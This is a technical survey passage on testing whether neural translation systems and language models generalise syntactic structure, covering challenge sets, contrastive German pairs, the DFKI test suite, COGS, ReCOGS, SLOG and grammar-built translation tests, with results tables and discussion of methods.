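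The comparison with the phrase-based system is somewhat unfair, because Isabelle and colleagues chose their examples partly from experience of what such systems get wrong. Still, the challenge set showed a difference between neural and phrase-based systems that was barely visible in BLEU, the usual measure. BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. A second phrase-based system, trained with additional French text, scored 2.3 BLEU points more than the first but only one point more on the challenge set. The smaller neural system scored just 0.4 BLEU points more than that second system but 21 points more on the challenge set.

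A yes-or-no question about one construction does not detect errors elsewhere in the translation. The smaller neural system translated "John believes Bill to be dishonest" as "John croit que le projet de loi est malhonnête", which refers to a legislative bill instead of a person named Bill. The translation still passed because the question concerned only the form of the clause. The small number of items is also a weakness, because a single judgement changes the score by 33 points where a construction has three sentences.

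Isabelle and Kuhn (2018) wrote the 506 items in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* and judged the output themselves. They tested Google Translate and DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018. Google's overall score rose from 63.6% to 66.2%, and DeepL's from 76.5% to 77.5%. Of the items, 206 concern structure, and the others concern idioms, prepositions and similar vocabulary. Google passed 142 of the structural items on each date and DeepL passed 160, so the net improvement came entirely from vocabulary. The results cover only three months, but they show that a system's overall score can rise without a better score on structure.

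French-English items with verbs like "promise" test whether a system correctly chooses "himself" or "herself", as in "Max promised his daughter not to sacrifice himself". In January 2018, DeepL and Google each got three of the five items right. On five items with reversed arguments, DeepL got all five right and Google got one.

Both sets and their reference translations are public, so systems trained later may have seen the answers. Tests that generate new sentences from a known grammar can avoid this problem.

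### Contrastive translation pairs

Judging translations by hand limits the size of a test. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) avoids this limit by applying the minimal-pair method to translation. Its test set, LingEval97, contains about 97,000 pairs built from 22,191 English sentences and their human translations into German, taken from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). To make each pair, a program parses the German sentence and introduces one error, for instance by making a singular verb plural.

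The system being tested receives the English sentence X and scores both German versions. The score of a version Y is its average log probability per token:

score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Accuracy works as in BLiMP, with the human translation as the version that should score higher.

| Error | Pairs | Word-piece system (%) | Character system (%) | Best system at WMT16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
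| Article has the wrong gender | 21,813 | 95.6 | 93.9 | 98.7 |
| Verb has the wrong number | 35,105 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 96.6 |
| Verb has the wrong separable particle | 2,450 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 96.1 |
| Negation inserted | 22,760 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Negation deleted | 4,043 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| Name misspelt | 3,490 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.4 |

Sennrich mainly wanted to know whether a decoder that writes one character at a time can keep a sentence grammatical. The character system's BLEU scores were within about half a point of the word-piece system's. The contrastive pairs showed a clearer difference, especially when the subject and verb were far apart. When they were adjacent, the word-piece system got 95.2% of agreement pairs right and the character system 94.5%. When more than 15 words separated them, the word-piece system got 90.7% right and the character system 82.3%. According to *Context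 in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a later comparison of recurrent, convolutional and Transformer systems found similar scores for all three on this test, with the recurrent systems particularly competitive on long-distance agreement.

As with other minimal pairs, the ranking does not show what the system would write. For the source sentence "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half", the human translation puts the object first: "Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski". The character-level system gave a higher score to the version with the plural verb "hatten", which agrees with "Gelegenheiten" instead of "Robert Lewandowski". But its own translation, "Robert Lewandowski hatte in der ersten Hälfte die besten Möglichkeiten", put the subject first and used the correct verb. On another item where it also scored the wrong verb higher, its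 own translation did contain an agreement error.

Sennrich argues that a wrong ranking can matter even when the system's own translation is fine, because some translation tools make the decoder continue from words a user has typed. That is a good reason to care about the result, but the result doesn't measure how often the system makes mistakes when it translates without user input.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading minimal pairs can be. They tested English-German systems for errors that such systems hardly ever make, such as replacing an ordinary noun with "Ding" ("thing"). A small Transformer trained on a larger one's translations scored the correct version higher in 94.7% of these pairs. If that result predicted its output, about one sentence in twenty would contain a misplaced "Ding", but such errors were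 very rare in its translations.

Vamvas and Sennrich then built new pairs from the output of four commercial translation systems instead of human translations. This text was closer to what the tested systems would write. Accuracy on the "Ding" pairs rose to 98.7%. On subject-verb agreement, the small system's error rate fell from 8.6% to 2.1%, and the larger system's from 2.9% to 0.8%. So most of the apparent agreement errors seem to have come from sentences that the systems would not have written.

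The two sets of agreement pairs are not equivalent, however, because the researchers dropped machine translations they could not check automatically, which left 6,701 pairs instead of 31,978. Machine translations may also contain fewer difficult constructions. Vamvas and Sennrich consider that appropriate if the aim is to predict a system's output, but recommend human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual text. Janarthan and colleagues found the opposite problem in their altered versions of English, where minimal pairs missed errors that appeared when the models generated text freely.

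### Large suites with pattern rules

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has developed a test suite that checks the system's own output on a larger scale. *Fine-grained evaluation of German-English Machine Translation based on a Test Suite* (Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues, 2019) compares 16 systems using a version with 5,000 German sentences. The sentences cover 106 phenomena in 14 categories, with particular attention to verb tenses and moods.

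For each sentence, language professionals write regular expressions, patterns that a program can look for in the translation. The patterns cover only the part of the sentence relevant to the phenomenon. In an item from *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020), a translation of "Er las gerne Novellen" (he liked to read novellas) passes if it uses "novellas" and fails if it uses "novels". A person judges any translation that no pattern matches.

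*Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2019) reports results from running the suite on 16 systems from that year's WMT. The systems did badly on idioms, modal verbs and multi-word expressions. They also had trouble with verb valency (which objects and prepositions a verb takes) and pseudo-clefts (sentences like "What she needs is sleep"). Only some of these problems are purely syntactic.

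Like the hand-judged sets, the suite can miss errors outside the relevant part of the sentence. The patterns also work only for translations that somebody has anticipated. In the English-Russian version at WMT25, people still had to judge about 45% of the outputs.

### Large language models at WMT

The DFKI suite first covered GPT-4 in *Linguistically Motivated Evaluation of the 2023 State-of-the-art Machine Translation* (Manakhimova, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on German and Russian. The most useful breakdown by construction is in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates ten systems at WMT25 on translating 465 English sentences into Russian. Wenyiil, Algharb and Yandex, all entries to the translation competition, shared the highest score of 93.1%. Google's Gemini entry was not significantly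 worse. General-purpose models, including Claude-4 and GPT-4.1, were in a middle group.

| Construction | Items | Gemini (%) | Claude-4 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Average of ten systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case required by the verb | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Passive | 12 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 | 98.3 |
| Conditional | 12 | 100 | 91.7 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Infinitive clause | 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.8 |
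| Participle clause | 12 | 100 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Resultative ("skied the trail clean of snow") | 8 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| Cleft ("It was not war that…") | 3 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Gapping (a repeated verb left out) | 5 | 100 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 78.0 |
| Verbal multi-word expression | 12 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Semantic roles | 11 | 63.6 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| All items | 465 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.9 |

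For this language pair, the best models have largely solved case, passives, conditionals and most kinds of subordinate clause. They still have trouble with semantic roles, meaning who or what plays which part in an event. These items are probably the suite's closest match to the reversed arguments that every system failed on in 2017. The suite has too few items on clefts and gapping to say much about either.

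Manakhimova and colleagues applied the standards of university translator training and failed even grammatical translations if they followed the English too literally. One source sentence includes the words "it was not war that completely ravaged East Asian states". Russian normally puts the most important information last, so a good translation ends with the word for "war". Weaker translations copied the English construction, which sounds unnatural in Russian.

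Other failures are more strictly grammatical. Russian verbs have different forms for completed and ongoing actions, and English often leaves this distinction to context. In "The teacher handed out worksheets, but I didn't get one", both actions are complete. Some translations used the ongoing form for "handed out", which clashes with the second verb. As with "arrogante", the decoder has to mark something that the English words leave out, and it can infer it only from the rest of the sentence.

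None of the categories isolates subject-verb agreement across a distracting noun. The annotators expected basic accuracy and fluency, so an obvious agreement error would presumably have counted against a translation, but the results don't measure how often such errors occur. The models tested were also from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Automatic scoring would make larger tests possible, but it is least reliable on some of the constructions relevant to this report. *Machine Translation Metrics Are Better in Evaluating Linguistic Errors on LLMs* (2024) tested whether automatic measures could find the errors in 137,000 items from 100 translation systems. The measures were more accurate on translations by large language models than on those by dedicated encoder-decoder systems. Clefts and pseudogapping (a kind of ellipsis) were among the hardest constructions to score.

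The WMT organisers have concluded that ordinary tests are becoming too easy. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe an effort to choose harder texts. In its call for test suites for October 2026, WMT (2026) notes that general tests sometimes fail to distinguish machine output from human translation, and that a high average score can hide serious errors. The call also allows researchers to use language models to write and score test suites, as long as they describe this clearly and it does not bias the results. That would reduce manual judging, though people would still need to check the constructions that automatic scoring handles badly.

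### Where a multilingual model settles word order

Challenge sets show whether a translation has the right structure, but not how the decoder arrived at it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studies how three multilingual language models choose word order. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts. One prompt contains an instruction to translate "I saw the green car" into French, followed by the partial translation "J'ai vu la". The other contains an instruction to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, followed by "Ik zag de". The next word should be a noun in French and an adjective in Dutch.

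The researchers then copied the network's internal values at one layer from the Dutch run into the French run, and looked at which word became most probable. This is what happened in Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Layer copied | Most probable next word | What now comes from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
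| From layer 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and meaning |

At layer 14, the model produced an adjective, as Dutch requires, but it was still French and had the original meaning. The network therefore seems to determine the word order before the word's language. The researchers found this sequence in eight of nine combinations of model and construction. The constructions were adjectives with nouns, verbs with objects, and modal verbs with infinitives.

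The evidence for a separate word-order stage is modest. Copying a layer raised the probability of words like *verte* by an average of at most 10 percentage points, and by almost nothing in the smallest model, mGPT. A second method gave some support in the other two models. When they translated "den roten Apfel" ("the red apple") into French, their middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red", matching French word order, where the noun comes first.

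These experiments show how a model chooses the next word in a short phrase, not that it plans the structure of a whole sentence, and they do not test long-distance dependencies. In every test, the target language alone determined the correct word order, but in the Russian cleft sentences the order depends on which word the speaker wants to emphasise. A model could have a reliable mechanism for putting French nouns before adjectives and still get the Russian sentences wrong.

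## COGS: unseen sentence structures that parsers handle and sequence decoders do not

None of the translation tests controlled exactly what was in a system's training data, so a correct output might come from a similar sentence in that data. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) removed this uncertainty by generating training and test sentences from a grammar and keeping chosen combinations out of the training set. The task is semantic parsing, in which a system converts an English sentence into its logical form, a formal statement of the sentence's meaning.

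The training set contains 24,155 examples, and the test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 types of generalisation. Eighteen types are lexical, like the "hedgehog" example. The other three are structural:

- Prepositional phrases move from objects to subjects, as in the earlier cake example.
- Prepositional phrases nest at most two deep in training ("the ball in the bottle on the table") and three to twelve deep in the test.
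- Clauses nest at most two deep in training ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") and three to twelve deep in the test.

Kim and Linzen trained small LSTMs and Transformers on these data alone and counted an output as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The models scored 96 to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds but averaged 16 to 35% over the 21 types. On the structural types, they scored zero or nearly zero. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. In 90% of the errors on deeper nesting, the model ended its output too early.

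Overall scores on COGS can be misleading, because a model that solved every lexical type and no structural type would still score 86%.

### One sentence worked through

"The baby on a tray in the house screamed" belongs to the first structural type. Yao and Koller fine-tuned T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder model with 220 million parameters, on COGS and compared its output for this sentence with the correct one:

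| Meaning | Correct output | T5's output |
|---|---|---|
| There is a particular baby | `*baby(x1)` | `*baby(x1)` |
| There is a particular house | `*house(x7)` | `*house(x10)` |
| The baby is on the tray | `baby.nmod.on(x1,x4)` | (missing) |
| There is a tray | `tray(x4)` | `tray(x4)` |
| The tray is in the house | `tray.nmod.in(x4,x7)` | `tray.nmod.in(x4,x7)` |
| The baby screamed | `scream.agent(x8,x1)` | `scream.agent(x2,x1)` |
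| The baby screamed the tray | (not part of the meaning) | `scream.theme(x2,x4)` |

Each number is a word's position, counting from 0. "Agent" marks who does something, "theme" marks what the action affects, and "nmod" marks a phrase that modifies a noun.

T5 makes the tray the object of "screamed", a verb that takes no object. It also numbers the screaming event 2, the position of "on". In many training sentences the verb is at position 2, followed by a noun with a prepositional phrase, so T5 seems to have written the logical form of something like "The baby ate a tray in the house". It also refers to a word at position 10, although the last word is at position 8.

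### Meanings, trees and part-of-speech tags

The logical notation itself could have caused these errors. Yao and Koller therefore turned the same sentences into two simpler tasks, writing the constituency tree and writing the part-of-speech tag of each word. This table gives the percentage of exact matches:

| Output | System | Phrase in subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical types |
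|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| Meaning | T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| Meaning | LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Meaning | AM parser | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tree | BART | 0 | 9 | 22 | 99 |
| Tree | T5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| Tree | Neural Berkeley Parser | 84 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Tags | BART | 0 | 6 | 19 | 98 |
| Tags | T5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| Tags | Lookup table | 92 | 98 | 100 | 92 |

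BART and T5 fail in the same places on all three tasks. In the tree for the baby sentence, T5 labels "on" as a verb and leaves out "screamed". When tagging, it writes eleven labels for nine words. Length cannot explain the failures on subjects, because those test sentences are no longer than the training sentences.

LeAR and the AM parser are compositional semantic parsers, which build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) explains how the AM parser does this. A neural network predicts a small piece of meaning for each word and a dependency tree that connects the words. Fixed rules then join the pieces. The Apply operation fills an empty slot, as when "baby" fills the agent slot of "screamed". The Modify operation attaches a modifier, as when "on a tray" attaches to "baby".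 A noun with a modifier can still fill a slot, so a modified subject requires no new operation. The network still has to predict the right links, and the parser makes a mistake in about a fifth of the sentences with modified subjects.

The AM parser's scores come from a larger training set, with 100 examples instead of one for each word that a lexical test depends on. According to Yao and Koller, the extra examples help it only with lexical generalisation, so the comparison on structure is still reasonable.

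### Is the encoder or the decoder responsible?

An encoder-decoder model could fail because its encoder loses the sentence's structure or because its decoder cannot use it. To test the encoder, Yao and Koller froze BART's encoder and trained two probes on its output vectors. One probe labelled every stretch of words as a type of phrase or as no phrase. The other labelled the relation, such as agent, between each pair of words. A sentence counted as correct only if every label was right.

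| Probe | Probe's training data | Phrase in subject (%) | Nested clauses (%) | Nested prepositional phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | COGS training set plus test structures | 82 | 91 | 92 |
| Phrases | COGS training set plus test structures | 85 | 80 | 83 |
| Relations | COGS training set only | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Phrases | COGS training set only | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The probes recovered the structure of most sentences when their own training included some of the unseen structures. Probes given random vectors instead did far worse, so the information must come from the encoder. Yao and Koller conclude that BART's encoder represents the structure but its decoder fails to use it.

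The last two rows complicate that conclusion, because a probe does not write text, yet it fails as badly as the decoder when its training data lack the structures. This suggests that producing one token at a time is less of a problem than learning a general rule from examples that never show the structure in its new position. The phrase probe resembles the scoring half of a chart parser. The Berkeley parser also trains its encoder for the task and searches for the best complete tree, and it scores 84 to 98% from the same kind of training data, so one or both of those additions probably make a large difference.

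Yao and Koller then gave BART the correct constituency tree as its input, written with brackets, in both training and testing. It scored 0% on meanings for phrases in subjects, 5% for nested clauses and 8% for nested prepositional phrases, about as low as without the tree. Training BART on syntax as an additional task raised overall accuracy by 1.0 point, while using syntax to restrict attention in the encoder lowered it by 6.4 points.

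This is good evidence against the simple remedy of writing the tree into the input. But the bracketed tree for the baby sentence is also a new kind of string, because it has a prepositional phrase inside the first noun phrase. BART had to generalise to an unfamiliar tree instead of an unfamiliar sentence, and a network that computes directly over the tree might not have had the same problem.

### Questions with answers in English

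BART and T5 learned mostly from ordinary text, so producing logical forms and trees may put them at a disadvantage. Yao and Koller therefore wrote a version of COGS in which the answer is a piece of the sentence. For example, the answer to "What did Noah eat?" is "the cake on the plate". T5 scored 95 to 100% on the three structural types. BART scored 99% on subjects, 59% on nested clauses and 69% on nested prepositional phrases. However, the answers are in predictable places, so a model can find a subject by copying everything before the verb, without analysing the phrase.

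A harder version makes the answer depend on agreement:

- Oliver **said** that Noah discovers a boy and **slept**.
- Oliver said that Noah **discovers** a boy and **sleeps**.

"Slept" matches "said" in tense, so Oliver slept, and he said "that Noah discovers a boy". "Sleeps" matches "discovers", so it is part of what Oliver said. Training covered three of the four tense combinations, and the test used the fourth. T5 answered 16% correctly, and 22% on a similar set in which singular or plural verbs show which noun a relative clause modifies. BART scored 37% and 14% on the two sets, but it was unreliable even on the combinations seen in training.

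A version of BART that only picks the first and last word of the answer scored 6% and 0% on the two sets. It scored 100% on both when Yao and Koller restricted it to phrases in the correct tree. But that restriction nearly reveals the answer, because it excludes wrong answers such as "that Noah discovers a boy and slept", which is not a phrase in the correct tree of the first sentence.

These low scores may also reflect an ambiguity in the training data. Suppose the unseen combination has both the main verb and the last verb in the past tense. The rule "leave out the last verb only if it and the main verb are both in the present tense" fits the other three combinations, and so every training sentence, but is wrong on every test sentence. T5 got every familiar combination right and most of the unseen ones wrong, as would be expected if it had learned a similar rule. It may have detected the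 agreement but generalised from it differently from an English speaker.

### What the lookup table explains

The best system for structural types on the part-of-speech task stores each word's most frequent tag in the training data and always outputs that tag. It has no information about phrases or nesting, but it still scores 92 to 100% on the structural types because it has to write exactly one tag per word, and a word like "on" is a preposition wherever it appears.

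Yao and Koller count this table as structure-aware because its design uses some linguistic knowledge beyond the fact that a sentence is a sequence of tokens. Under that definition, the success of structure-aware systems is weak evidence that decoders need grammar, because restricting the form of the output can be enough for a system to succeed.

The same objection applies in part to the Berkeley parser. Its output always covers every word once, so it cannot drop "screamed" or add a word. But it still has to decide where each phrase begins and ends, which that restriction does not determine. The version of BART that picks a first and last word also always produces a valid piece of the sentence, yet it failed when agreement determined the answer. So restricting the output probably explains the result on tags and only part of the result on trees. Yao and Koller did not measure how much it explains,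 which would require making BART or T5 write valid trees over exactly the words in the sentence, for instance with the general output constraints that exist for formal languages.

### Training settings and notation

Some of the original failures on COGS came from poor training. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised a Transformer's overall accuracy from 35% to 81%, mainly by training for longer and encoding the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. But in Yao and Koller's breakdown, this improved Transformer scores 95% on lexical types and 0% on all three structural types. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, cites two later attempts that also failed on structural types. Petty and colleagues found that networks of up to 32 layers stayed near 0% on them. Lake and Baroni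 used a special training method and got over 99% on lexical types but 0% on structural ones.

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, make a stronger objection. They argue that many of the zeros come from details of the logical forms that have nothing to do with meaning. The notation requires the exact position of each word, so longer sentences need numbers that never occurred in training. It also ties prepositional phrases to high numbers, because objects come late in a sentence. They tested both points by changing the training data:

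- They joined existing examples together to make longer ones, without any deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose well above the best sequence model they compared with.
- They moved some objects to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lended"). A small Transformer's accuracy on phrases in subjects rose from 0% to 18.6%.
- They added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose to 24.7%, or to 82.7% if the new phrases had the same label in the output as prepositional phrases.

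The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the training data now contain modified subjects with the label the test requires. The model can transfer a pattern from one kind of modifier to another, but this is easier than inferring the pattern from objects alone.

Wu and colleagues also question whether the subject test is fair, because a learner that sees prepositional phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that they belong only there. Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, replaces word positions with random numbers and accepts any output with the right meaning. A Transformer still scored only 4.5% on prepositional phrases in subjects, and an LSTM 13.4%.

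A different notation helps much more. Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*, used one without numbered variables, in which "A girl in a house sneezed" becomes `sneeze(agent=girl(nmod.in=house))`. Plain T5 then scored 88.2% on phrases in subjects, compared with 0% in the original notation, but only 24.1% on nested prepositional phrases and 32.3% on nested clauses. Wu and colleagues object that this notation can change the meaning, because it represents "A zebra needs to walk" the same way as "A zebra needs a zebra to walk". This flaw doesn't affect sentences like the one about the girl, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

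Notation therefore explains many of the zero scores on logical forms, but not the failures on trees and tags, which contain no numbered variables.

Bruns tested whether a Transformer could do the task at all by hand-writing a solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. The program uses 19 flat sentence patterns and never builds a tree. When finding the agent or theme of a verb, it ignores any noun that follows a preposition. On a version of ReCOGS that keeps the original positions, it scored 92.2% on phrases in subjects and 100% on every other type. A Transformer trained in the usual way scored 19.7% on phrases in subjects.

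So a Transformer can represent a solution, but training usually doesn't find it. The result also means that a perfect score on COGS would not prove that a model uses trees. Bruns predicted 96% of one category of errors in the trained Transformer by considering what the program would do without the preposition rule. In those errors, a noun inside the prepositional phrase takes the place of the real subject or object, much as "cabinet" can attract the verb in "The keys to the cabinet".

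### Adding the missing structures to the training data

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, left T5 as it was and used a grammar to write more training examples. The grammar consists of paired rules that build an input and its output together. For a task in which "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, one rule is:

NT → ⟨NT₁ twice, NT₁ NT₁⟩

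NT stands for any phrase, and NT₁ has to be the same phrase on both sides. The program begins with one rule for every complete training example and repeatedly replaces rules with smaller, reusable ones. It searches for the grammar G with the lowest value of

L(G) = Σ [ |α| + |β| − c(α, β) ]

where α and β are the two sides of a rule and |α| and |β| are their weighted lengths. The term c(α, β) is never positive, and it falls further below zero the less reliably the two sides occur in the same examples. The formula therefore favours short rules whose sides belong together. Since the grammar has only one symbol for all phrases, a phrase learned in object position can also fill the subject position. The program samples new pairs from this grammar and adds them to T5's training data.

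In Yao and Koller's 2022 comparison, the augmented T5 scores 100% on all three structural types, but they add that it handles nesting only as deep as in the generated examples. The grammar generalises, and T5 learns from its output. The notation also contributed, because Qiu and colleagues used the variable-free version, in which plain T5 already does well on subjects.

In their 2024 paper, Yao and Koller tried a simpler method. They sampled meanings from a grammar of the logical forms and had a second model turn them into English. The results depended heavily on how they chose the samples:

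| Added training data | Phrase in subject (%) | Nested prepositional phrases (%) | Nested clauses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 24.1 | 32.3 |
| Meanings as simple as those in training | 89.4 | 51.2 | 43.5 |
| All grammar rules equally likely | 92.9 | 87.8 | 50.7 |
| Meanings distributed as in the test | 94.6 | 96.7 | 95.1 |

The last row is an upper limit because it uses information about the test that would not normally be available. It shows that T5, whose decoder has no built-in grammar, can write deeply nested structures accurately after seeing enough suitable examples, which in this case come from a grammar.

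### SLOG

COGS tests only three structural types, which is a narrow basis for claims about syntax. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends it to 17, adding relative clauses, questions and centre embedding. It also addresses some objections to COGS. Its scoring ignores the numbering of variables and the order of statements. Its training data include standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table", to indicate that modifiers are not confined to objects. The training sentences nest up to four deep but skip depth three, so one test uses a depth that is new but no greater than the deepest seen in training.

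T5 scored 40.6% overall and LLaMA, an early open language model from Meta, scored 40.1%, while the AM parser scored 70.8%. Li and colleagues also tested the effects of output length and nesting depth separately. When the correct output was longer than any in training, T5 and LLaMA got none of the deeply nested sentences right. When it was no longer than the training outputs, T5 scored 37.0% on nested prepositional phrases, 17.7% on nested clauses and 0% on centre embedding, while the AM parser scored 100% on all three. Length therefore explains much of the failure, as Wu and colleagues argued, but not all of it.

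The results for modified nouns show what else goes wrong:

| Position of the modified noun | T5 (%) | LLaMA (%) | AM parser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to **a cat on the mat** | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| Emma gave a fish to **a cat on the mat** | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| Emma gave **a cat on the mat** a fish | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
| **A cat on a mat** ate a fish | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |

Accuracy is lowest when a noun separates the verb from one of its arguments, as "mat" does in "A cat on the mat froze". The models often interpret the mat as the thing that froze. The AM parser has the same tendency, but it is weaker.

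Explicit structure helps only with constructions it can express. The parser scored 0% on questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because the link between "saw" and "what" crosses the main verb and this version of the parser cannot produce crossing links. T5 scored 24.9% on this type of question.

LLaMA's scores on subjects are also hard to interpret, because its pretraining text certainly contained subjects with prepositional phrases, although not paired with logical forms. Li and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether a pretrained model has generalised or whether the construction was already in its pretraining data. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that a smaller intervention, pretraining T5 on such transformations, improved its performance on deep centre embedding by 8 points in one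 version and 14 in another.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest SLOG results come from small systems with specialised designs. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, trained a network that learns how to combine phrases by repeatedly passing information between each word and its immediate neighbours. Its training targets still come from a hand-designed set of 24 grammatical types.

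*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) later replaced the learned rules with fixed ones from combinatory categorial grammar. Each word receives a type that specifies what it combines with and on which side. "Screamed" has the type S\NP, so it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its left. A prepositional phrase has the type NP\NP, so it modifies the noun phrase on its left, whether that phrase is a subject or an object. A network chooses the types, and a chart parser combines them.

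| SLOG type | T5 (%) | AM parser (%) | Wei, learned rules (%) | Wei, fixed rules (%) | Wei, fixed rules, larger encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| Clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 99.3 |
| Prepositional phrase in subject | 0.8 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
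| Relative clause in subject | 0.2 | 55.8 | 4.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| Question reaching into another clause | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
| All 17 types | 40.6 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

The learned rules handle any depth of nesting but fail on every prepositional phrase in a subject, and T5 fails on nearly all of them. The fixed rules get over 90% of these cases right with almost the same types. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the view that moving a phrase to a new position requires a rule that the training data do not provide.

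Wei's learned-rule system averaged 41.4% on questions containing modified nouns, but it got every sentence right in six subgroups and every sentence wrong in the other four. Wei says the failures occurred because the training data contain no questions. However, Li and colleagues, who made the data, describe simple questions such as "What did Emma see?" in the training set, so that explanation needs revising.

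The 90.7% should not count as evidence about grammar in general, because Wei designed the 26 types to cover the constructions in COGS and SLOG, and some exist only for relative clauses and questions. With the same encoder as the AM parser, the fixed-rule system leads by 5.1 points, less than the 6.4-point standard deviation across its own training runs.

*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) describes more formally what a learner must do. For each COGS generalisation type, it identifies which things that differ in the training data the learner must treat as the same, such as two positions in a sentence. This gives a way to describe the missing inductive bias, but not yet a language model that has it.

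There do not seem to be published COGS or SLOG scores for the leading large language models of 2025 and 2026. Wei's July 2026 comparison still uses the 2023 scores of T5 and LLaMA. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes COGS-QL, a version for testing large language models with examples in the prompt, but it simplifies the output notation, which alone makes a large difference to scores.

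Current models may no longer fail. In 2022, Drozdov and colleagues reached 95.0% on CFQ, a related benchmark for turning questions into database queries, by prompting a large language model to work through each question in parts. A fine-tuned T5 with three billion parameters scored 83.8%. A high score on COGS today would be hard to interpret, however, because the data have been public since 2020.

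## Translation tests built from a known grammar

COGS controls what a system sees in training, but its logical forms led to disputes about notation. Translation avoids these disputes because the output is an ordinary sentence, but most sentences have several good translations, so a test that accepts only one would mark correct output as wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by generating each sentence and its translation together from one grammar.

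A synchronous context-free grammar has rules with two right-hand sides, one for each language. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, give this small example for English and Japanese, where VB stands for a verb:

```
S  → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩
NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩
VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩
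```

To translate "I open the box", a program parses it with the English halves of the rules. It finds a subject, "I", and a verb phrase containing "open" and "the box". It then keeps the tree but replaces the English halves of the rules with the Japanese halves. The second rule puts the verb after its object, so the result is "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

The program gives exactly one answer if the English sentence has one parse and each English half has one Japanese counterpart. Real languages meet neither condition, so a test designer has to impose them. The designer also needs more symbols than this example has. The example uses NP for both subjects and objects, so it pairs the nonsensical "the box open I" with "hako wo watashi wa akemasu", another Japanese way to say "I open the box".

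### SGET

*Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2024) introduces SGET, a set of English sentences with Japanese translations built with a grammar-driven translator. Japanese word order is fairly free, but SGET accepts only the basic order of subject, object and verb. In ambiguous sentences like "The man noticed the girl in the house", the translator always attaches the last phrase to the noun before it, so the girl is the one in the house. The training data follow the same conventions, so scoring a system by exact match is reasonable.

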